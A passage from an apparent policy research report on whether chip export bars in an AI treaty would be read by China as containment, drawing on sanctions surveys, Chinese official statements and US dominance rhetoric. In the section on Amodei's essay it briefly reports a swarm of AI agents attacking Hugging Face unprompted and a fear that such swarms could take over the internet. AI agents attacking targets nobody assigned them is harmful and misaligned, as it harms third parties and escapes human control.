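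The results don't show whether a right of appeal would persuade a country to join anything, because all three countries were already in the EU and had accepted its rules. In Hungary and Poland, whom people blamed for the sanctions depended heavily on whether they supported the government. In both countries, 56 percent of government supporters blamed the EU, and only 10 to 12 percent blamed their own government. Among opposition supporters, 62 percent in Hungary and 71 percent in Poland blamed their own government.

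Sejersen (2019), in *Severing the lifelines of tyranny*, found that Venezuelans were more willing to support sanctions on named members of the regime than on the whole country. According to Blauberger and colleagues, they also saw sanctions as more legitimate when the sender appealed to human rights than when it called Venezuela a threat. The preference for targeted sanctions was strongest among moderates, weaker among opposition supporters, and absent or reversed among regime supporters. This suggests that a treaty should justify its chip restrictions by a danger all countries share and avoid describing outsiders as threats. But the people least open to such wording were those closest to the regime, and a comparable group in Beijing would decide whether China joined.

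### Resistance without suspicion

Coercion can also harden people's resolve even when they have learned nothing new about the other side's intentions. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reports a February 2016 experiment in which 1,761 Americans, recruited online, read a story about a dispute with China over military flights in the East China Sea. When the story included a Chinese attack that killed an American pilot, the share willing to use force to assert American claims rose from 40 to 64 percent, and the share willing to accept some economic cost rose from 57 to 66 percent.

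An attack might reveal that China is more hostile than people had thought, so the researchers added two versions in which only luck differed. In both, Chinese planes made the same dangerous passes at an American plane, but in one they hit it and killed the pilot, and in the other they just missed. Readers of the two versions had similar beliefs about China's military intentions, yet those who read about the collision preferred a tougher response. A further version, in which the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, had no effect. The researchers attribute the reaction to concern for honour and reputation.

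If the same happens with trade, a government could resist a chip bar because giving in would look weak, even if it believed that joining would end the bar. In the earlier worked example, this would raise the drawbacks of joining, C, without changing the suspicion of containment, p. Reassuring outsiders about the treaty's motives would then solve only part of the problem. The reaction would presumably be milder than in these stories, though, because refusing a shipment doesn't kill anyone. An early trial of the survey in China gave similar results, so the reaction is probably not limited to Americans.

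Governments can also add to the public pressure against conceding. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to study public pressure on leaders in China. It argues that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. If Beijing denounced a draft treaty as containment, it would be harder for China to join later, even if the denunciation had begun as a bargaining move.

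The experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* more directly addresses whether targets expect the pressure to stop. A nationally representative sample of Americans considered a hypothetical dispute in which China was the coercer. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro report that the answers support their theory about power and promises of restraint. The respondents were in the position Chinese officials would be in under a Western chip treaty, but Chinese officials might not react the same way.

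### Chinese opinion on US trade and technology restrictions

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. They reminded some respondents of American protectionism and then asked everyone about trade policy. The reminder substantially reduced support for free trade in all three experiments. Two parallel experiments on high-tech innovation policy had the same result, so these findings are among the closest existing evidence on chip controls.

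The respondents wanted higher barriers against American goods, but this explained only a small part of the drop. They had also become less keen on trade with other countries. Steinberg and Tan compare this to laboratory games in which people become less generous to everyone after one player treats them badly. They also found that reminding people in Argentina of American tariffs lowered support for open trade there. If this pattern extends to treaties, past American chip controls could make the Chinese public less willing to cooperate even under a treaty that the United States did not write.

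In the same article, Steinberg and Tan suggest that people might react less strongly to trade barriers that come through an institution such as the World Trade Organization, or that apply to many countries, than to barriers that one country imposes on their own country. They did not test this comparison, which is the one needed to judge an AI treaty's restrictions.

Another randomised experiment, *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, reminded Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. It then measured their willingness to share personal data with companies and with central and local government. The increase reported in its title fits the idea that outside pressure makes people more willing to contribute to a national effort, but does not show whether they would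 accept a treaty.

The newest survey evidence, which is not experimental, comes from China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026). It reports that the Chinese public would support retaliation against new tariffs or export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy. Respondents preferred to answer chip sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics need, rather than by investing in China's own chip industry. This suggests that they wanted to harm the United States as well as replace the missing chips. But the survey asked about a new round in a trade war with Washington, which is likely to make respondents think of retaliation.

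Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* gives reason to interpret such hostility cautiously. It finds that Chinese people who dislike the United States tend to be more pessimistic about cooperating with it, but that the two attitudes are distinct, so someone can dislike the United States and still think an agreement with it worthwhile. It also finds that survey respondents are less emotional than the Chinese internet suggests.

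### Why sanctions records are hard to read

Statistical studies have the advantage of covering real governments. They usually count a sanction as a success if the target changed the disputed policy.

Early studies found, surprisingly, that sanctions by several countries succeeded less often than sanctions by one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) argued that informal coalitions tended to break down as their members resumed trade with the target, and that an international organisation could help prevent this. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used a newer dataset that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions, and found that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often.

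This is modestly encouraging for a treaty bar, but it does not show that targets find multilateral sanctions less hostile. If organisations help mainly by stopping members from cheating, their sanctions work because they hurt the target more. That benefit might also be smaller for chips, because few countries make them and a coalition would have fewer suppliers to police.

International organisations also choose different targets. Sejersen lists 21 regimes whose members faced asset freezes or travel bans from the UN, the EU or the United States between 2000 and 2017. The UN sanctioned members of 11 of these regimes, six of which were fighting civil wars, and the EU sanctioned members of all 11 too. The regimes in Russia, Belarus and Syria faced EU and American measures but none from the UN, where any permanent member of the Security Council can veto them. A success rate for UN sanctions is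 therefore based mostly on weak or isolated governments, and will never include China, which has its own veto.

It is also hard to establish whether rivals concede less than allies. Blauberger and colleagues cite earlier research in which allied democracies seemed more sensitive to sanctions than distant autocracies, as Drezner's theory of conflict expectations would predict. But studies of imposed sanctions miss the early concessions that Drezner pointed out, and the illustrative numbers below show how this can hide a real difference.

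| | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Governments threatened | 100 | 100 |
| Concede at the threat | 60 | 20 |
| Face sanctions | 40 | 80 |
| Concede under sanctions | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 25% | 25% |
| Success rate including threats | 70% | 40% |

A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would conclude that allies and rivals respond equally. Including threats corrects that error but can introduce another. Governments may threaten their allies only when they expect the allies to yield, which would make allies look more cooperative than they are.

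Another problem with counting concessions, according to Sejersen, is that researchers can hardly ever observe how much a regime values the policy it is being pressed to change. A regime will resist almost any pressure to drop a policy it considers essential to its survival, but mild pressure is enough if it cares little about the policy. A low success rate may therefore reflect ambitious demands more than weak sanctions. Most demands in these records also differ greatly from a request to cap AI training and admit inspectors.

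By the start of 2017, the senders had completely lifted the measures in four of the 21 cases on his list. They did so in Ivory Coast and Liberia years after the targeted rulers had lost power, and in Burma and Uzbekistan after political reforms. The list gives a suspicious official few examples of compliance bringing quick relief, although this is not evidence of bad faith, because many of the other regimes had not done what the senders asked.

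### An experiment on chip restrictions

None of these studies tests an AI treaty. The experiments were mostly done with ordinary citizens, whose views constrain their governments only loosely, especially in China. Most of the sanctions punished a country for something it had done, whereas a trade restriction on countries outside a treaty is partly meant to encourage them to join. A better experiment would survey people who advise or work for the governments of China, India, Brazil and Malaysia about a single chip restriction, described in several ways.

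Every version would describe the same AI treaty, with the same cap on training and the same inspections, and most would add the same ban on selling advanced AI chips to outsiders. The researchers would then vary three details at random:

- **Sponsor:** the United States and its allies, the United States and China together, or a council that all member states elect.
- **Legal basis:** an article of the treaty, or parallel export controls under each supplier's own law.
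- **Effect of accession:** sales resume automatically once a state joins and passes inspection, or the founders decide case by case.

These make 12 combinations. Another group would read about the treaty without any chip ban, since only that comparison can show whether the ban makes joining more or less attractive. Chinese respondents would need different wording for the joint American and Chinese version, because China would be a founder in it, not an outsider. They could read that China had helped negotiate the treaty but had not yet joined.

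Respondents would estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely the sponsors would be to keep restricting their country even if it complied. This would measure how strongly they believe the restrictions are meant as containment. They would separately say whether they would advise their government to join. If the choice of sponsor changed the first answer but not the second, the perception of containment would be real but would matter little for membership. If a clause automatically resuming sales changed both answers, drafters would know to protect it in negotiations.

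The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. If 40 percent would recommend joining under one legal basis and 50 percent under the other, researchers would need nearly 400 respondents for each version, or almost 800 in each country, to meet the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several versions, as in the Hungarian and Polish surveys, but experts would soon notice which details were changing. Researchers could address this by analysing each person's first answer separately.

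Researchers can run the same survey in several countries. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a 2022 survey experiment in 11 places, including India and Malaysia. China would be harder to survey because serving officials would probably repeat the government's position or decline to answer. Retired officials and scholars at state-linked institutes might speak more freely, but they would still be judging a treaty that did not exist, and they would lose nothing if they were wrong.

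## What Chinese officials and state media say about AI restrictions

Chinese officials comment on almost every new American AI restriction, and some of their objections would apply equally to an AI treaty that denied chips to states outside it. Nobody has yet asked the Chinese government to respond to such a treaty.

### What the ministries object to

In January 2025, Washington issued the AI diffusion rule, which exempted close allies. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of introducing hierarchies into AI to preserve its hegemony, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. He said this effectively deprived developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress. He also accused Washington of misusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" and said the policy raised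 concerns about a new Cold War in technology. The Commerce Ministry said the rule hindered other countries' normal trade with China.

On 27 July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry responded to reports that US officials might sanction Chinese AI companies over "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a spokesperson called the American approach "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" if the US acted, but the same statement also asked for more dialogue on AI.

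Both ministries spoke again on 17 November 2026, the day after the US issued its rule on remote access to chips. Guo called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its own law to other countries' business. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he also said they contradicted understandings between the two governments. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the US had departed from a consensus between the two heads of state. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted and urged a return to consultation.

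| Objection | When officials raised it | Would it apply to a treaty bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington interferes in trade between China and other countries | January 2025, November 2026 | Less, if those countries had agreed to the bar themselves |
| The rules rank countries | January 2025 | Yes, if a few founders keep special powers |
| They deprive developing countries of technology | January 2025 | Yes, for developing countries that stay outside |
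| Washington applies a double standard | July 2026 | Less, if the founders accept the same limits |
| The rules break understandings between the two governments | November 2026 | Not if China helped to write the treaty |
| They aim to suppress China | January 2025, November 2026 | Less, if the bar clearly ended when China joined |

Only the last of these objections amounts to a charge of containment. A treaty could weaken most of the others through its membership or terms, but nearly all of them would still apply if the United States and its allies wrote it alone.

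The November complaint about broken understandings suggests that Beijing still sees some value in agreements with Washington, since it would have less reason to appeal to one if it expected nothing from them. But the complaint also shows that Beijing may now have little trust in American promises. The new rule came less than eight weeks after President Xi Jinping visited Washington.

### An essay that asked for both

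The closest thing to a direct test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for both a worldwide slowdown and continued chip controls on China in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

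Amodei proposed three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though Amodei did not propose halting training. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

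Amodei included chip controls in his plan because he thought democracies could slow down only if they stayed well ahead of China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep their lead "as large as possible", to give them "breathing room". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted measures against distillation and better protection against model theft. But he also wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China".

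In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". On those terms, Washington would refuse China the chips even if China cooperated fully, and protecting a lead in that way is close to the definition of containment. The Chinese response therefore shows how Beijing reacts to a restriction that cooperation would not lift. It is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would react to a treaty under which China could regain access by joining.

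### How Beijing answered

Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, responded in an editorial the next day, 13 September. The editorial conceded that the essay looked like a "rational statement" about safety but found a "hidden agenda" behind it, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026). It attributed three measures to this agenda: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argued that Amodei wanted to strangle China's AI development first, then negotiate a slowdown once the gap had widened.

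The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* quotes the editorial as calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". The charge that Amodei would strangle first and negotiate later is partly fair. He had said that the steps could happen in any order, so he was not asking governments to postpone talks. But Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, had argued that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would "augment" efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the company wanted to negotiate from a position of strength.

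The Foreign Ministry was briefer and milder. Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The Korea Times takes this as a reference to Amodei's warnings about China, though Guo could also have meant warnings about AI. It is unclear whether the Commerce Ministry responded to the essay. Stan reports that it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", but The Korea Times connects the ministry's remarks that week with American accusations of distillation.

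The criticism focused on the controls and on who would make the rules. All three measures on the editorial's list were aimed at China, and the list did not include outside evaluators or a slower pace. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Global Times also objected to "regulatory monopolies" and to shutting China out of global AI governance. That objection applies to the second step, in which democracies would set limits among themselves. The newspaper also argued that excluding China would increase the danger of losing control of AI. The bluntest rejection of a slowdown came from President Trump, who called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy".

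This does not show that Beijing would accept a slowdown. Chinese companies would gain if their American competitors slowed down alone, so Chinese officials had no reason to argue against it. Nobody had proposed a verified limit on Chinese training to them. There is also no way to know how they would have received the same essay without its passages on China.

Amodei was also an especially unwelcome messenger because the Chinese press had been attacking his company since the May paper. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for urging Washington to slow China down when it should have been advocating dialogue. Suspicion also came from outside China. When Amodei published an earlier policy essay in June, the technology news site The Decoder responded with *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*,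 which used almost the same phrase as Global Times would in September.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the difficulty more neutrally to reporters. She asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants to work with China on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting China's access to the computing power needed to build it.

### Do they believe it?

Chinese officials have good reasons to accuse Washington of containment whether or not they believe it. At home, the accusation lets them blame foreigners for a shortage of chips. Abroad, it lets China speak for other countries that the rules affect. In the January 2025 statement, Guo presented China as one developing country among many, and Xi has called for an AI governance framework among Global South countries.

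Much of the language is also routine. In January 2025 and again in November 2026, Guo accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. Between those dates, according to a headline in Global Times, the ministry made the same complaint about a ban on US government agencies using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That ban took customers from DeepSeek but did not keep any technology from China. Beijing would probably use these phrases about almost any American restriction, so they are weak evidence of how it views a particular one.

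State media are even less direct evidence of the government's beliefs than official statements are. In March 2025, Global Times called American warnings about Chinese AI a recycled containment strategy, and its September editorial went well beyond what the Foreign Ministry said about the same essay. The ministry may have been just as suspicious but held back because Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, and neither government had much to gain from a quarrel over an executive's blog post.

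In an essay published on social media on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a better idea of what officials fear. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, but he also wrote at length about how that advantage could harm China. Citing the capabilities of American companies' systems, he warned that some countries could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, posing serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted China to speed up work on a system to manage AI security risks.

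Chen's worry makes a treaty harder to design. He takes some AI risks seriously, but the ones he described come largely from a foreign government or company being ahead in AI. A cap on training that left the United States ahead would preserve that danger, and denying chips to China while it stayed outside the treaty would make it worse.

People outside the government have less reason to repeat its position. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese-language post on the personal blog of Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China in September. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone, and that Anthropic controlling it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked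 him to remove it.

In the passages that Zhang translates, Liu fears that a few companies will keep powerful AI to themselves, and he does not mention chip controls. He is also unhappy about the race he is in. He writes that if he slowed down his own company's training, its competitors would continue and his career would end the same way. A binding agreement is supposed to solve that problem, but he would be unlikely to trust one that Anthropic had designed.

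Posts like this show that some of the distrust is sincere, but not how common it is, because people express stronger feelings on the Chinese internet than in the surveys Gueorguiev studied. Censorship also affects what readers see. Liu stopped partway through one passage, saying the censors might not let it through.

Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China and find it hard to take American convictions at face value. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, she explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei simply wants democracies to lead in a technology that will bring national power. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang is one observer generalising about a large group, but if she is right, a treaty's founders could do little to reassure such analysts by explaining their motives, even honestly, because the analysts would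 look instead at who gained from the rules.

### Profit as the motive

Some Chinese critics see commercial self-interest rather than containment in American proposals. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, read Anthropic's May paper as an attempt to protect the company's sales. In September Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This criticism is closer to the "economic imperialism" complaint over the ozone treaty than to the fear that a government is determined to hold China back.

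The two explanations are compatible, and Global Times printed both, but they call for different responses. If Chinese officials mainly suspected commercial motives, the treaty's founders could offer market access or adopt rules that burden their own companies. Neither step would reassure officials who thought Washington wanted China to be weak.

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have discussed American safety arguments more calmly. In an article about an Anthropic report on AI that builds its own successors, they explained how such systems could improve faster than governments could respond, and gave the company's figures for how much of its code Claude now writes. In another article, they grouped Anthropic's May paper with a White House memorandum on distillation and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American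 ones. They described the bill's purpose as further restricting China's access, so they apparently would not see a restriction as neutral just because more countries had signed on to it.

A restriction may be seen as containment even if it applies to everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality. The order covered America's allies as well as China, but Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compared it to Cold War tactics.

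### Would China accept restrictions it had helped to write?

The most encouraging official remark came from Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, in a Newsweek interview published on 30 September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that he urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and to treat it as a new area for cooperation. "We need to jointly install guardrails and brakes", he said, "rather than engaging in an arms race". He also said the two governments had held a first AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

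The word "brakes" suggests some limit on AI development itself, which goes further than the usual call for cooperation. "Jointly" fits the ministries' other complaints, which are largely about rules that Washington makes alone. But Xie was an ambassador speaking in an interview a few days after a summit, and his phrase is far from a negotiating position. He did not say what the brakes would be, who would check them, or what should happen to countries that refused them.

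Xie also said that openness does not create insecurity, and that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation" are the real source of risk. As an example, he said that a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, had helped during the July attack on Hugging Face. A treaty that stopped members from sharing AI models with outsiders would contradict this position, even if China had helped write the treaty. A ban on chips alone would conflict with it less directly.

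None of these officials accepted that a jointly written AI treaty might deny technology to states outside it. The closest precedent is the chemical weapons treaty, where China has joined non-aligned states in saying that outsiders should get no benefit from it. On AI, Guo's stated aim in January 2025 was an open and non-discriminatory environment that benefits all countries, and the UN resolution he cited was about helping countries build their AI capacity. Officials might view a treaty differently if it gave China a say over who received chips, but they would have little reason to say so before anyone had offered them such a treaty.

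## US "AI dominance" language and the credibility of a neutral treaty

A Chinese official who suspects that a treaty's restrictions on chip sales are meant to contain China could support that view largely by quoting US officials. Since 2022, officials under presidents of both parties have described a lead over China as an aim in itself, and states outside any US-sponsored treaty would judge it by those statements.

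### From "as large of a lead as possible" to "dominance"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser said the aim of US export controls had to change (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said that year's technology sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm.

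Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the United States led in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which China signed. In his introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the plan proposed to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that deal with AI. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

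In September 2026, Trump said that efforts to slow AI down could let China eclipse the United States, The Korea Times reports. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Commerce Department used milder words for its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the United States "the global leader" in advanced computing and in super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The rule's stated aims are to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to stop others from using it to threaten national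 security. The security aim would suit a treaty, but the bureau's standard description of its own work puts "treaty compliance" in the same sentence as "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

The bureau would probably enforce an AI treaty's trade rules on American exporters, as it already does for the Chemical Weapons Convention. China has accepted that arrangement for chemicals since 1997, but the United States is not trying to keep a lead in chemical weapons, as it is in AI.

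### Why a lead is different from a limit

A cap on training is an absolute limit that inspectors can check, whereas a lead depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose that China joined a treaty, obeyed every rule, and its companies then caught up with American ones. An American government that had only wanted the cap would be satisfied, but one that had wanted to stay ahead would have a reason to keep refusing to sell China chips or to think of new conditions. A country outside the treaty that hears Washington ask for a permanent lead can therefore expect the refusals to continue even after it joins and complies, even if the treaty promises that they will end.

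Sullivan's change of policy strengthens this argument. The United States could reach a two-generation lead and then sell older chips, but the goal of as large a lead as possible has no such stopping point. In a Foreign Affairs essay written after he left office, Sullivan argued that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" if it was to prevail, which suggests he did not think it had one.

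The United States has also twice restricted chips that Chinese buyers could previously buy legally. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* describes how Nvidia modified its chips to meet the October 2022 limits before officials changed the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 needed a licence too, with a presumption of denial. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, criticises the controls, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

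Washington's response to chips built to sit just below the threshold is weaker evidence of containment than it looks, because officials who only wanted to keep powerful chips away from the Chinese military would also have responded. Washington also broke no promise, since it had not promised China anything in return for good behaviour. Triolo himself reports that Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, thinks the export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

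The argument also assumes that a government that wants a lead will put it above everything else. American officials might come to fear losing control of AI enough to give up some of their lead to prevent it, and their earlier statements would then be a poor guide to their behaviour. MIRI's draft treaty is very close to the centralised control that Kratsios rejected, so the United States would be publicly reversing its position by sponsoring it. Some governments would take that as a sign of real alarm, while others would suspect a new tactic.

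### Two speeches by Scott Bessent

Defenders of the United States can argue that talk of dominance is meant for American voters and that foreign governments know to discount it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two speeches to very different audiences in 2026, which allow a rough check of this argument.

Bessent spoke at the Economic Club of New York in June, and the headline of Seth (2026) gives his main message: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He also described semiconductors and AI as sources of national power in which the United States must lead, according to Fox Business' *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft*.

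On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations at a dinner where the Chinese ambassador also spoke. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he described the American objective as "to de-risk, not to decouple". His wish for more balanced trade "does not reflect hostility", he said, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). He presented the new AI dialogue with Beijing as a way to guard against shared risks. But he also told the guests to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

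The tone did change with the audience, though the competition remained in November. Chinese state media were selective too. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reported Bessent's remarks on shared risks but left out his warning about illusions. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week, and both governments had reasons to sound friendly. Beijing can evidently overlook American talk of rivalry when it wants good relations with Washington, which suggests that the talk alone would not keep it out of a treaty.

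Executive Order 14179 is harder to discount because it gave instructions as well as a slogan. It told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's earlier order on safe and trustworthy AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action found to be an obstacle to the new policy of dominance, as far as the law allowed.

Even so, strong language has been a bad predictor of strict controls. Biden's officials spoke of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies, but kept extending the controls to more technologies until they left office. Trump speaks of dominance, yet he dropped Biden's worldwide licensing rule and allowed some advanced chips to go to China. One reason may be that dominance can also mean market share. A government that wants the whole world to buy American chips is reluctant to restrict their sale, and might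 also be reluctant to sponsor a treaty that strictly bars sales to states outside it.

Domestic politics may shape the rules as well as the speeches. The November rule appeared less than a week after Bessent's friendly dinner speech, and the bureau announced that his department and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia.

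Doshi served under the other party and may have been trying to score a political point. If he is right, the rule was not part of a long-term plan to hold China back. But that would hardly reassure a state outside the treaty, because the next controversy could likewise undo a promise to resume chip sales once it joined.

### The missile treaty of 1987

Rivals have signed arms-control treaties after much harsher language than this. In March 1983, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In December 1987, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Moscow agreed to this even though the US government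 openly wanted to weaken it and was still denying it technology through the Western export-control committee CoCom.

The details of the case are less encouraging. Reagan had softened his language from early 1984, so the treaty was signed after the height of the hostility. It also didn't depend on a promise about trade, since each side gave up weapons the other could count and the Soviets did not expect the embargo to end in return. By contrast, a state that joined a chip treaty would have to accept limits and foreign inspectors in the hope that other governments would supply it with chips, perhaps for decades, and those governments could change their minds.

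At their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against nuclear missiles, with Gorbachev. According to the American notes, Gorbachev answered that he could not take this seriously from a country that would not share oil equipment or even milking machines. The meeting broke down over the shield. The missile treaty became possible only after Gorbachev agreed, in February 1987, to negotiate it separately from the shield.

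Hostile speeches did not prevent a treaty under which both sides destroyed the weapons it covered. But existing trade restrictions made an American offer of technology hard to believe, and a dispute over a new technology delayed the whole agreement for months. A Chinese official who was told that China would get chips after joining the treaty might doubt the offer, as Gorbachev did.

The treaty supports those who say that a government's words matter less than whether it limits itself. Reagan gave up missiles that the United States had only recently deployed in Europe. There is little comparable in AI so far. Trump has cited American leadership as a reason against new guardrails. Bessent expects the dialogue with China to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, which would not commit either side to build less.

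The November rule shows the same imbalance. Its new licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries exempt companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption has a practical basis, because Washington can more easily punish an American company that lets chips leak. But a treaty that claimed to be neutral could not treat data centres differently based on their owners' nationality. Limiting American companies' own AI training, with inspections to verify the limit, would do more for the treaty's credibility than any change in US language.

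### A formula for selling to China

Some American decisions look more like commercial bargaining than containment. Washington suspended its "affiliates rule" as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025). It later relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip and put a 25 percent tariff on it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A government determined to hold China back regardless of China's conduct would have had no reason to allow chip sales in return for tariff revenue.

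The conditions for these sales are more ambiguous. A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licences for China only if total shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of shipments to US customers. The exporter must also show that the sales will not take up factory capacity needed for American orders of similar or better chips. If Nvidia shipped a million chips of one type to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau combined.

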